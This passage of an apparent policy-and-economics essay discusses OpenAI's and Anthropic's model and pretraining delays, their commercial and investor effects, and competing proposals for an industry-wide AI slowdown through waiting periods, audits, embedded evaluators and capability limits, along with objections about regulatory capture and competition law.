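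The commercial cost of shelving GPT-6.1 is harder to measure. If the model would otherwise have come out in October, customers waited two to seven weeks longer for its replacement. Anthropic released new models on 22 September and 9 November, so it had an opportunity to win customers. But GPT-6 Astra remained available, and at least by its own account, OpenAI had not fallen far behind. When GPT-6.2 arrived, the company said the model beat Anthropic's strongest Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

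OpenAI was reportedly seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion in September and $1.25 trillion in November. The pauses and the postponed listing may each have contributed to the difference, but the reports may not be using the same definition of valuation.

There is more direct evidence that an earlier delay set Anthropic back. It held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Rivals seem to gain when one company waits four months, but when both companies slow down at about the same time, as they did in August, neither should gain much on the other.

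Anthropic has most recently delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei said the company wanted stronger safeguards first and had moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security. Smaller research projects continued and will make up some of the lost time. He said the company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January.

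The blog Tech Trenches objects that outsiders never saw the original start date for pretraining and won't see when training starts. But Anthropic had already told investors in its October listing documents that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Tech Trenches accepts that there was probably some delay. It also points out that the products earning money this quarter arrived on time, so the delay is a poor test of whether Anthropic would give up current sales.

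Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose by 16% on 30 November, the day Amodei announced it, according to the Chinese version of the same news report, UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. Some investors might have welcomed the news, but the rise doesn't show that they did, because the company also joined a set of major share indexes that day, which forces some funds to buy. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, argues that a slower pace would suit the companies, because each new model costs far more than the last and slowing down would make it easier for investors to see a path to profit. If he is right, fear of rivals keeps these companies spending more than their investors would like.

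### Asking for a limit that applies to everyone

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination and international cooperation. Altman agreed within hours and promised to accept such evaluators too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the general direction. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest developers took nine hours to endorse a slower pace.

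The companies risked little by agreeing, since none of them had to slow down unless the others did. Such statements could still be useful in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, where a company's willingness to slow down depends on what it expects its rivals to do. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that by the end of November the companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House, but there were no new laws.

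In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei argued that only a law could make every company comply. He proposed compulsory risk assessments and audits, government power to block training or releases, and a 60- to 90-day wait before a company could use a much stronger new model to develop the next one. Anthropic said it would start with a 14-day wait of its own, with exceptions for safety and security work.

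A waiting period would make racing less profitable, because a company couldn't immediately turn a new model into a bigger lead. Embedded evaluators address hidden progress, provided their findings reach someone who can act on them. Under Anthropic's voluntary 14-day period, the company itself decides which research counts as safety work.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied the same day with a proposal to limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards work before moving to the next level. One suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Pachocki conceded that companies calculate it differently. It is also a poor measure of what a model can do, since reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text.

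David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. Large developers can spread the fixed cost of audits over more sales than small ones can. Amodei wants the rules to cover only companies at or near the frontier, but hasn't said where that line would be. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that this is capture, which he says usually happens slowly and out of public view. The plan's opponents have interests of their own. Jensen Huang, who also disagrees that the industry needs to slow down, runs Nvidia, which sells the chips used to train AI.

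The companies may not be allowed to agree on a slowdown. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit output, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal.
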